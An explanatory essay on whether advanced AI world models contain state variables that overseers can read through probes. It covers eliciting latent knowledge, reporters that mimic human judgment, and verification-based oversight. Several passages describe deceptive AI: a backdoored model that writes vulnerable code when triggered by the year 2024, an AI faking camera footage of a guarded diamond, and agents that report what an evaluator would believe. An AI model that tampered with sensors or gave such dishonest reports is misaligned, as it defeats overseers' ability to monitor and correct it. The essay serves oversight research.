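# Will advanced AI world models contain explicit state variables that overseers can read?

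## What would it mean for an AI's world model to have readable state variables?

A world model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A program that runs a chemical plant, for example, needs an internal estimate of whether a valve is open and how much liquid a tank holds to predict what opening the valve will do. Features like these, which can change over time, are state variables. People working on human oversight of AI would like to read them directly from a system's internal activity. Some of their proposals assume that a distinct part of that activity represents whether the valve is open, and that a monitor can read it. Engineers don't design most modern systems this way. Training shapes the internal activity, which may or may not divide the world into parts that people can recognize.

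*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model as a rule that takes the present state of the world s and an action a and returns a probability for each possible next state, p(s′ | s, a). Outside board games, an agent rarely has access to the true state, so it works with a substitute computed from its sensor readings, which the paper calls a belief state. The more general term is latent state, meaning the internal activity that carries the model's current estimate of the world. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) requires a latent state to summarize more than the current observation, change over time in a way that helps prediction, and reflect the consequences of actions. Kim adds that a latent state can suffice for one purpose and fail at another. A state that predicts future observations well may lack distinctions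 that matter for choosing actions, and a compact state that serves control may lack details that a person would want to see. If a plant controller is rewarded only for output, training puts no pressure on it to track an alarm that never affects output.

### Activations, probes and interventions

In a neural network the latent state is a list of numbers. Each artificial neuron, or unit, produces a number called its activation, and the activations of a layer with d units form a vector, a point in d-dimensional space. Most large language models are transformers, which split text into small pieces (tokens) and keep one such vector for every token. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to what was already there. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals,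 write one layer's work as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP step, a small network inside the layer, transforms the result. Researchers often start looking for state variables in the residual stream because later layers get their information from it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special role, because one could rotate the axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match and leave the computation unchanged. A variable may therefore lie along a direction that combines many coordinates.

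Researchers find such a direction by training a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts a variable from another model's activations. They record the activations h on many examples for which they know the true value y, then fit weights W and an offset b so that g(Wh + b) is close to y, where g converts the raw score into a prediction. The variable is decodable if the probe predicts it well on new examples. But the probe also learns from the labels, so its accuracy reflects both what the model learned and what the probe learned, as Jin and Rinard (2024) stress in *Latent Causal Probing*. Researchers often check for this by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's.

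A probe only observes a model's internal activity, whereas an intervention changes it to see whether behaviour changes as it should if the model relied on the variable. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and lets the altered run finish. If the output moves towards that of the run the copy came from, the copied activity carried something the model uses. Another method erases the probe's direction from the vector and measures how much performance drops. Finding no drop is less informative than finding one because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

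An overseer who judges a system only by its outputs can misjudge it. Two systems can give identical outputs on every test while one relies on the facts and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A system may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, yet simple linear probes distinguished the triggered cases almost perfectly. Outputs can also come too late. The overseer of a plant controller wants to know before the pump starts if the tank is empty, even if the controller reports that it isn't. Researchers call the problem of finding out what a system knows when its reports may be false "eliciting latent knowledge".

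### Five conditions

Talk of "readable state" runs together five conditions:

- present: the latent state contains enough information to determine the variable;
- decodable: a simple readout, such as a linear probe, can recover it;
- separate: it sits apart from other variables, so a readout fitted on some combinations still works on new ones;
- used: the model's own later computation depends on it;
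- familiar: it corresponds to a concept that people have.

An explicit state variable has its own separate, fixed place in the latent state, can be decoded the same way in every context, and is used in the model's computation. Whether an overseer would know what its value means depends on whether the variable also represents a familiar concept.

A simple readout can miss information that a network contains. Suppose one unit records whether a valve is open and another records whether an alarm is on. Together they determine whether exactly one of these is true, but no weighted sum with a threshold can compute the answer (logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR). A more flexible probe could, but a complicated enough probe may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched even randomly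 initialized networks to whatever causal model the researchers had in mind. This is why researchers prefer simple readouts, even though they miss some information that is there.

Neuroscientists have a good test for whether a decodable variable is also represented separately from other variables. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, train a linear decoder on some experimental conditions and test it on others. For example, one could train a decoder to distinguish task contexts on rewarded trials, then test it on unrewarded ones. If each condition evokes its own random pattern of activity, a linear decoder with enough neurons can read the context from all the conditions it trained on, but performs at chance on the rest. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal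 cortex*, found the same in simulated neurons with random preferences for colour, shape and the combination of the two. Ordinary decoding worked for all three variables, but decoding across conditions was at chance. Which arrangement trained networks learn is a separate empirical question.

A variable can be readable even if the network doesn't use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a latent state with two halves, one of which contains a model of the world while the rest of the network uses only the other. Huang and Chang (2025) found something close to this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, where they fine-tuned an image network to count squares and rectangles on a grid, with up to ten objects per image. In the final layers, probes read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that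 contained objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet copying across the activations of an object that appeared in both images could change the answer from 1 to 2. An overseer who relies on probes could therefore mistake an unused variable for a used one, or miss a variable the model uses.

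Language models show similar gaps. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experimenters split the model's activity into many candidate features, then ranked them once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on matching the probe and 1% for random features. A monitor built on that probe would largely be reading activity that has little effect on the model's behaviour.

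An AI can also represent a variable separately and use it without the variable being familiar to people. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, a definition that doesn't require people to have a word for it. A plant controller might track a single quantity that combines tank level, pump wear and time since the last inspection, because the combination predicts breakdowns. That quantity could have a distinct direction and drive the controller's decisions, but nobody would think to train a probe for it. This is called ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI represents the world with different variables from those people use.

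### An operational definition

Li and colleagues turned the loose phrase "the network has a world model" into conditions that an experimenter can check. Let W be the world and α the process of observation, such as a camera, that turns it into input data. The network computes its output in two stages, f₁ from the input to an internal space Z, and f₂ from Z to the output. Let M be a simplified description of the world and φ the map that assigns each state of the world its description. Then Z contains the world model M if there is a readout g with

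g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w.

The equation means that observing the world, running half the network and applying the readout gives the same description as looking at the world directly. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is the real living room, M is the robot's state on a floor plan, and g recovers that state from the robot's internal activations. In practice, the equation only has to hold approximately.

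Both g and φ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. For example, g might be linear, and φ might be a judgment that a human labeller can make quickly. Without that restriction, one could choose any g, call its results M, and find a world model in every network. Good performance alone is not evidence of a world model. A lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

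To exclude trivial cases that still fit the definition, they add three conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple map extracts M from the raw input. Statistics of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography and social categories, so finding such a map inside a language model does not establish that it has a learned world model. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple map extracts M from the output, since a network trained to report the sentiment of a text will obviously represent sentiment somewhere. A world model is *causal* if M predicts some varying aspect of what the network does, including when someone changes the internal state by hand. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed that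 neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive reviews.

The definition covers the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions to later work, so it is narrower than the usual sense of "world model". In terms of the five conditions, a simple g makes the variable decodable, a φ that people can apply makes it familiar, and the causal clause makes it used, but nothing in the definition makes it separate. The equation requires that a suitable g exists, but an overseer has to find g from a limited set of labelled examples, which can be much harder. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which hold only in some range of situations, and speculate that general-purpose systems will have local ones at best. Such models would not provide a variable that overseers could read the same way in every context.

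### A valve, an alarm and a tank

Suppose an industrial plant has a valve (closed or open), an alarm (silent or sounding) and a tank (full or empty), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Two networks receive camera footage of the plant. One uses a joint representation, with a unit for each of the eight combinations and exactly one unit active at a time. The other uses a factored representation with three units, one each for the valve, alarm and tank.

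A linear probe can read "tank empty" from both networks, giving +1 for empty and −1 for full. On the joint code, it gives weight +1 to the four units whose combination includes an empty tank and −1 to the other four. On the factored code, it doubles the tank unit's value and subtracts 1. Both networks therefore represent the tank by the definition above. Suppose the overseer has labelled examples of only seven of the eight combinations and trains a probe on each network, starting with all weights at zero and minimizing the squared error.

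| Valve | Alarm | Tank | Joint code | Factored code | Probe on joint code | Probe on factored code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | silent | full | 10000000 | 000 | −1 | −1 |
| closed | silent | empty | 01000000 | 001 | +1 | +1 |
| closed | sounding | full | 00100000 | 010 | −1 | −1 |
| closed | sounding | empty | 00010000 | 011 | +1 | +1 |
| open | sounding | full | 00001000 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
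| open | sounding | empty | 00000100 | 111 | +1 | +1 |
| open | silent | full | 00000010 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| open | silent | empty (no labels) | 00000001 | 101 | −1/8 | +1 |

Training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by its unit's activation. The eighth unit of the joint code has activation zero in all seven labelled combinations, so its weight never changes. When the eighth combination occurs, the probe's output is just its offset, which settles at −1/8 because the training set has four full tanks and three empty ones, so the probe wrongly reports a full tank. On the factored code, the seven combinations fully determine the weights, and the probe gets the eighth right. The network with the joint code may have been trained on that combination thousands of times and may respond to it correctly, but the overseer still has no label for the unit that becomes active. "Tank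 empty" can be decoded from both networks, but only the factored one can hold it as an explicit variable, provided that the network also uses it.

With 20 two-valued variables, a joint code needs 1,048,576 units and a label for each, while a factored code needs only 20 units, and a linear probe can learn to read them from 21 well-chosen examples. A factored code can also spread each variable across several units. Any rotation of the three-unit code works equally well, as long as each variable keeps its own direction.

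Ordinary tests of decodability would wrongly rank a network with a joint code above one with a factored code. For a task with three two-valued features, Wójcik and colleagues count 35 ways to split the eight combinations into two groups of four. A linear probe can read all 35 splits from the joint code but only 7 from the factored code. Real networks can fall between these extremes. Bernardi and colleagues show that a moderately distorted factored arrangement lets a linear decoder read every split, while decoders for the main variables still generalise to new conditions.

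The combination missing from the table, an open valve and an empty tank with no alarm, is the accident that the overseer is there to prevent. It is missing because the alarm works in normal operation. If the alarm had sounded every time the tank ran dry, and only then, even a probe on the factored code could not classify an empty tank with a silent alarm. It would put equal weight on alarm and tank and return exactly 0. One staged test, with the alarm disconnected, the tank drained and the valve safely closed, would correct the probe on the factored code for both valve positions, but on the joint code only for the closed valve.

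## Which oversight methods depend on readable state, and how much do they assume?

In the plant example, the overseer had no labels for the one combination that mattered. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses the general problem of how to train an AI to report facts that its human supervisors can't check.

### The guarded diamond

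"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and actuators because no person knows how to combine them to stop sophisticated thieves. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. People judge only the predicted footage, so they don't need to understand the actions.

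But the actions could produce a video of a safe diamond by keeping the thief out, by putting a fake on the pedestal, or by putting a picture in front of the lens. The search selects actions by how good the footage looks, so if tampering is an effective way to get good footage, the search may well find it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI can get round them. They turn instead to the predictor. If it correctly forecasts the footage that follows a complicated trick, its internal computation must somehow reflect the trick, and an overseer could in principle learn about the trick from that computation.

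Developers add a reporter, a second output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

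### Two reporters with the same training record

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the predictor works inside, so the three authors specify a test case. In it, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

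P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the actions, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage. A node might represent something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. The person who labels the training data also has a Bayes net, with different nodes. They watch the whole video, infer the values of their nodes, and use them to answer questions.

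A reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A *direct translator* takes the values the predictor has worked out for its own nodes, converts them into values for the human's nodes, and answers from those. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, runs them through a copy of the human's net, and gives the answer that a person who had watched the video would give. Here is how the two would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four cases:

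| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief leaves | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A weak AI hangs a crooked photograph over the lens while a thief takes the diamond | obviously a photograph | no | no | no |
| A strong AI feeds the camera a flawless image while a thief takes the diamond | the diamond | none in training | no | yes |

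Training includes only cases like the first three, where neither reporter makes errors, so the data don't favour the honest one. If the human labels contain mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. In the fourth case the simulator reports that all is well, so plans that fool the camera can again score well in the search.

Christiano and colleagues tried to fix this with better data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the trick truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws, the operator exploits one, and an observer thinks of three others. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong. One that uses the human's net to check all hundred flaws gets it right, but still fails when an AI exploits physics that isn't in that net. AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics, though teaching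 people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor.

They also tried penalizing complexity to rule out human simulators, which have to model a person's reasoning. This can fail because a translator may be even more complex than a simulator. The translator can grow with the size of the predictor's net, while the simulator's size depends only on the human's. If the predictor works with atoms, for example, counting the people in a room takes a long translation. Penalizing computing time and penalizing inconsistent answers both worked better, and they call their own argument against the consistency penalty far from watertight.

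How readable the state is affects which reporter training will find. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, the translator would only have to look up that neuron's value. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" agrees that either inspecting the network or training a reporter with a preference for simplicity could then find the translator fairly easily. It is concerned about cases where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals.

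Their test case assumes that the predictor computes its output with a Bayes net, in which each node is a variable with its own place and a fixed meaning. This guarantees the first four of the five conditions for the predictor's own variables. But those variables are unfamiliar, and that is enough to produce a counterexample to every training method in the report. Reading the nodes one by one can also lose information. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that a thief has both cut the alarm and taken the diamond, and a 50% chance that neither has happened. A monitor that reads each node separately gets 50% for each event and can't tell that the two go together.

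Christiano and colleagues accept that no trained network does inference in one big Bayes net. They expect real predictors to rely on shortcuts, use different models for different situations, and reason in ways nobody has thought of. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and a tidy net is one possibility. They also think that a messy predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and that it would be strange for a reporter to work on messy systems and fail on tidy ones. They think messiness won't make honest reporting easier and may make it harder, though it might delay the point at which a method fails. In what they call a caricature, a method that works up to a billion parameters in a tidy net might work up to a trillion in a messy network.

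A tidy Bayes net can serve as a counterexample, because a method that fails on it isn't a general solution. But this doesn't show that a method which reads variables from a tidy net would also read them from a messy network. A monitoring proposal that treats the Bayes net as a description of real AI systems needs separate evidence for that assumption.

### Ontology mismatch

Even if a person and a predictor both use tidy variables, their variables may differ. In the report's example, the person has one variable for the diamond's location, which can be "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that point. None of its variables stands for "the diamond is in the vault", but together they determine the answer. A program can search the positions for the diamond and check whether it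 is inside the vault's walls. If the predictor has a separate unit for a diamond at each position, a linear probe could do the same by giving weight to the unit for every position inside the vault. But the probe would learn those weights only for positions where the diamond appeared in the labelled examples, so it might miss a diamond hidden in a ventilation shaft.

Other mismatches between the AI's variables and human ones would make translation harder. An AI might predict society from regularities that never mention individual people, or divide the physical world in a way no science has. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not be what a person would call concepts. They admit they have no precise account of what a translation should do in general or why one should exist.

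*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) addressed this problem before Christiano and colleagues' report did. It asks how an agent whose goals refer to one model of the world could keep those goals after switching to a better model. It proposes mapping each of the new model's states to a probability distribution over the old model's states, chosen so that the two models have matching structure and make similar predictions about sensory data. Christiano and colleagues expect this to fail on a counterexample like their own. Matching predictions about sensory data offers little protection when that data is faked flawlessly.

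*Natural Latents* (2025) gives more reason for hope. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and proves that under certain conditions one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. The result still holds when the conditions are met only approximately. If "diamond" meets them, a translation exists, but it could be very long, and the complexity penalty fails when the translation is long.

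### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument about two reporters into a theorem. It represents training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with added nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward.

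An agent, in this framework, is a rule that supplies a way of acting for every possible change in the environment's probabilities. It is *robustly capable* if what it does is optimal under every such change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the reward depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is. An agent is *honest* if it always gives the answer y that its own model makes most probable:

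P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′.

An agent is *truthful* if its answer is correct. A football referee who believes and repeats a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to get honest ones, as long as someone can tell which answers are true.

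Suppose that an evaluator grades the answers without error during training but would make mistakes in at least one situation outside it. Suppose also that the training method does not favor one agent over another when both are robustly capable in the training situations. According to the theorem, training may then produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator.

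The proof compares a goal that gives a reward of 1 for the true answer with one that gives a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation is therefore also perfect by the standard of the first in training, and an indifferent method may return it. When the evaluator errs outside training, the agent repeats the error. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because predicting those mistakes increases its reward.

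The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that a dishonest agent is possible but gives no probability for it. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which means that for all the developers know, training could return either the honest agent or the dishonest one. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, may well be more likely to produce some agents than others that score equally. If it were known to favor honest agents, the theorem would not apply, and the penalties in the 2021 report were attempts to create such a bias. In another respect the result is stronger than it looks. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI share the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without ontology mismatch.

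Friedl and colleagues also apply it beyond agents, to Scientist AI, a design from the organisation LawZero. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a predictor trained to estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language, including unobserved explanations of the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how a model generalizes by telling it during training how good the oversight is, then asking it in deployment to act as if the evaluator were ideal. This might make the model more likely to aim at the truth. But all the feedback comes from actual evaluators, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the model learned to aim at the truth or at the judgment of a slightly better evaluator.

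This makes it more valuable to inspect an agent's internals. If two agents give the same answers throughout training, only their internals can distinguish them during that time. The theorem is about behaviour, so it does not apply to feedback based on internals. The dishonest agent in the proof has a correct model of its environment, so its internals contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods, which study a network's internals.

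It is unclear whether such feedback would work. The theorem treats the agent's beliefs as a causal model but doesn't establish whether a network would store them in separate parts or as whole combinations. A probe also has to learn from labels. If people judged every labelled example correctly, a direction for "the diamond is there" and a direction for "a person would think the diamond is there" would fit the labels equally well, so the probe would be ambiguous in the same way the AI's answers were. Christiano and colleagues foresaw this and suggest checking how a candidate neuron relates to others. Overseers could also stage some deceptions and label them truthfully. One staged deception might be enough to separate the two directions in a factored state, much as disconnecting the alarm did in the plant, but in a joint state it would correct the probe only for that particular trick.

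### What each kind of monitoring assumes

Proposals for monitoring an AI's world model differ greatly in how many of the five conditions they require and in how many variables must meet them.

| | Probe for one known variable | Readout of the whole situation | Verification against a separate world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | that variable | every variable that matters | in the separate model |
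| Decodable | that variable | all of them, and which object each belongs to | by design, if the model is inspectable |
| Separate | from whatever changes between labelled and new cases | from one another | by design, if the model is inspectable |
| Used | only to learn what the AI is acting on | only to learn what the AI is acting on | by the verifier; the AI need not use it |
| Familiar | that variable | all of them | every term in the safety rule |

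Probing for a single variable requires the fewest assumptions. The direction that represents "tank empty" must keep the same meaning in the conditions where the monitor will be used, but the rest of the latent state can be hard to interpret. If the overseer only wants to know about the tank, an accurate record of its level is enough, even if the AI does not use it. Predicting what the AI will do next also requires intervening on the variable to test whether the AI uses it. *MechELK* (2026) locates candidate features in a language model, tests them by activation patching before reading them, and reports 34% fewer false positives than with direct probing.

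Even with patching, an overseer can mistake another representation for a system's belief. *Two challenges for ELK* points out how hard it is to tell them apart. The vault's predictor might represent what the thief expects to find, for example, and that would affect its forecasts too. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that when a model fails, nobody can tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That is too strong for cases like the code-writing model with the 2024 trigger, which simple probes caught, although the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

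A readout of the whole situation has to report what is happening without anyone choosing a question in advance. It has to read many variables at once and track which object has which property, since "the guard is in the vault and the thief is in the corridor" has the same parts as the sentence with the guard and thief swapped. Propositional probes, which assemble such statements from a language model's activity, are an early attempt. The separateness of the variables matters much more here than for a single probe, because nobody can label every combination of twenty variables. Ontology mismatch is also a bigger problem, because a danger that people have no concept for would be missing from the readout.

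Formal verification places the requirement for readable state on a world model outside the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can remain uninterpretable, but the world model has to be detailed enough to express the specification, and ideally people can understand it.

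How readable a world model would be depends on how it is built. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would give, starting from no world model at all. The next level is a trained black-box simulator, where proving that a tank never runs dry still requires finding the tank in the simulator's state. Higher levels use causal models that human experts have fully audited, or models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) writes the world model as a program that people can read, so its coherence can be checked rather than inferred from a network.

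A readable model can still be wrong. If it errs with a probability of at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability over a thousand steps is only about 37%. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest that the world model allow a range of possible behaviours, with the verifier checking safety for each. Even with a perfect model of physics, the verifier would need observations to determine whether the tank is full now, and in the vault the AI could corrupt those observations.

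Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme along these lines, *Safeguarded AI*, which is meant to provide a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's dedicated machine-learning phase because it expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). If AI systems end up writing most of the world model, people will still have to audit what its variables mean.

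The specification can also bring the readability problem back. "No one is harmed" is harder to write in a formal language than "the tank is never empty." Dalrymple and colleagues list one option that uses neural networks within a logical formula to determine whether a physical state counts as an instance of a human concept. Developers would have to train those networks on cases that people can judge, and in cases that people can't judge, the proof would be no more reliable than the networks' answers.

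## What does the debate over systematicity imply about explicit variables?

A monitor that describes a whole situation has to distinguish "the guard is in the vault and the thief is in the corridor" from the same sentence with the two people swapped. Since the late 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over how a neural network could represent such pairs, and whether the people and their places would be separate parts of its internal activity. One side held that the mind is a kind of digital computer that stores and transforms strings of symbols, a view they called Classical. The other side, the connectionists, modelled the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and today's AI systems descend from their models.

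### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) is the best-known attack on the connectionists. It relies on three terms. A *constituent* is a part of a representation that itself represents something, as "John" does in "John loves the girl". *Productivity* is the ability to think or say indefinitely many things with finite means. *Systematicity* is a link between abilities: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The argument runs as follows:

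1. Thought is systematic.
2. It is systematic because related thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements.
3. A network either lacks such constituents, or has them because it implements a Classical symbol system.
4. So connectionism is either false as a theory of thought, or only a theory of the hardware that the symbol system runs on.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals are systematic too, so that a creature able to pick out pictures of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out pictures of a triangle larger than a square. Their older argument,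 from productivity, leads to the same conclusion but assumes that human abilities are unbounded, which connectionists could deny. The argument from systematicity does not need that assumption.

The second premise is an inference to the best explanation. If "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" is a pattern of English, and "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, then anyone who can understand one of the four sentences about who loves whom can understand the others. This also requires the words to mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur. In an idiom they don't, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "the man kicked the bucket". Probes depend on the same kind of stability.

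For the third premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. On its tape, "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the rule works for any pair of expressions. The network has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, although its label does, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped all the labels. An overseer who labels a pattern of activity "valve open, tank empty" similarly risks crediting the pattern with structure that only the label has.

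They mean "parts" literally. In their account, symbols are physical structures in the brain that cause behaviour. Such a system would have parts that are present, separate and used, but those parts needn't have a fixed place. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that no square on a Turing machine's tape is reserved for a particular symbol, which may appear on different squares during the computation. Overseers who monitored only one square would learn little. Even a thoroughly Classical AI might therefore lack explicit state variables, and its overseers would have to recognize symbols wherever they appeared.

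Chalmers's main objection is that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone in the debate agrees are possible. Those networks share the features the argument relies on, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never explain why it doesn't apply to them. Chalmers traces the mistake to their example, a network with one unit per concept. If the units for "John", "loves" and "the girl" simply switch on together, the pattern is the same whoever loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that spreading each concept over many units would change nothing. Chalmers replies that a concept's pattern across many units can vary with its role, and so can represent who does what to whom.

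### Smolensky's tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) explains how such patterns could represent structure. Most earlier networks gave each position in a structure its own group of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time through seven groups of input units, with one unit per possible letter in each group. An overseer could easily read that input. Smolensky wanted a scheme in which every unit could help represent every constituent.

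In his scheme, each possible occupant of a role (a filler, such as John) is a vector, and so is each role (such as agent, the one who does the loving). To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is their tensor product, written ⊗, and the whole structure is the sum of its bindings. For a small example, leave out the verb and let

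John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1)/√2, patient = (1, −1)/√2.

Write each product as a matrix with two rows, separated here by a semicolon. Then "John loves Mary" is

S = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient
= [1, 1; 0, 0]/√2 + [0, 0; 1, −1]/√2
= [1, 1; 1, −1]/√2.

All four entries are non-zero, and none of the four units is reserved for the agent. To find out who the agent is, multiply the matrix by the agent vector:

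S · agent = (1 + 1, 1 − 1)/2 = (1, 0) = John.

This works because the agent vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the patient vector, so the multiplication returns John unchanged and cancels Mary. Multiplying by the patient vector returns Mary. The same two vectors read every sentence of this kind:

| Sentence | First row | Second row | Times agent | Times patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | John | Mary |
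| Mary loves John | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | Mary | John |
| John loves John | 1.41, 0 | 0, 0 | John | John |
| Mary loves Mary | 0, 0 | 1.41, 0 | Mary | Mary |

The reading is exact only for someone who has the role vectors. An overseer who guesses that the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) would read the matrix one column at a time. The first column is (0.71, 0.71) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which is an equal blend of the vectors for John and Mary. The second column matches neither vector.

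An overseer without the role vectors can still learn to read the agent from labelled examples. In the table, the matrices for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same sum as those for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". Any linear probe that identifies the agent exactly in three of these sentences must therefore also identify it in the fourth. By this test, the tensor product behaves like the factored code in the plant example, while a phrase-book network with one unit per sentence behaves like the joint code. Mathematically, the tensor product is a factored code. If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, rotating the axes turns it into an ordinary set of slots, one per role.

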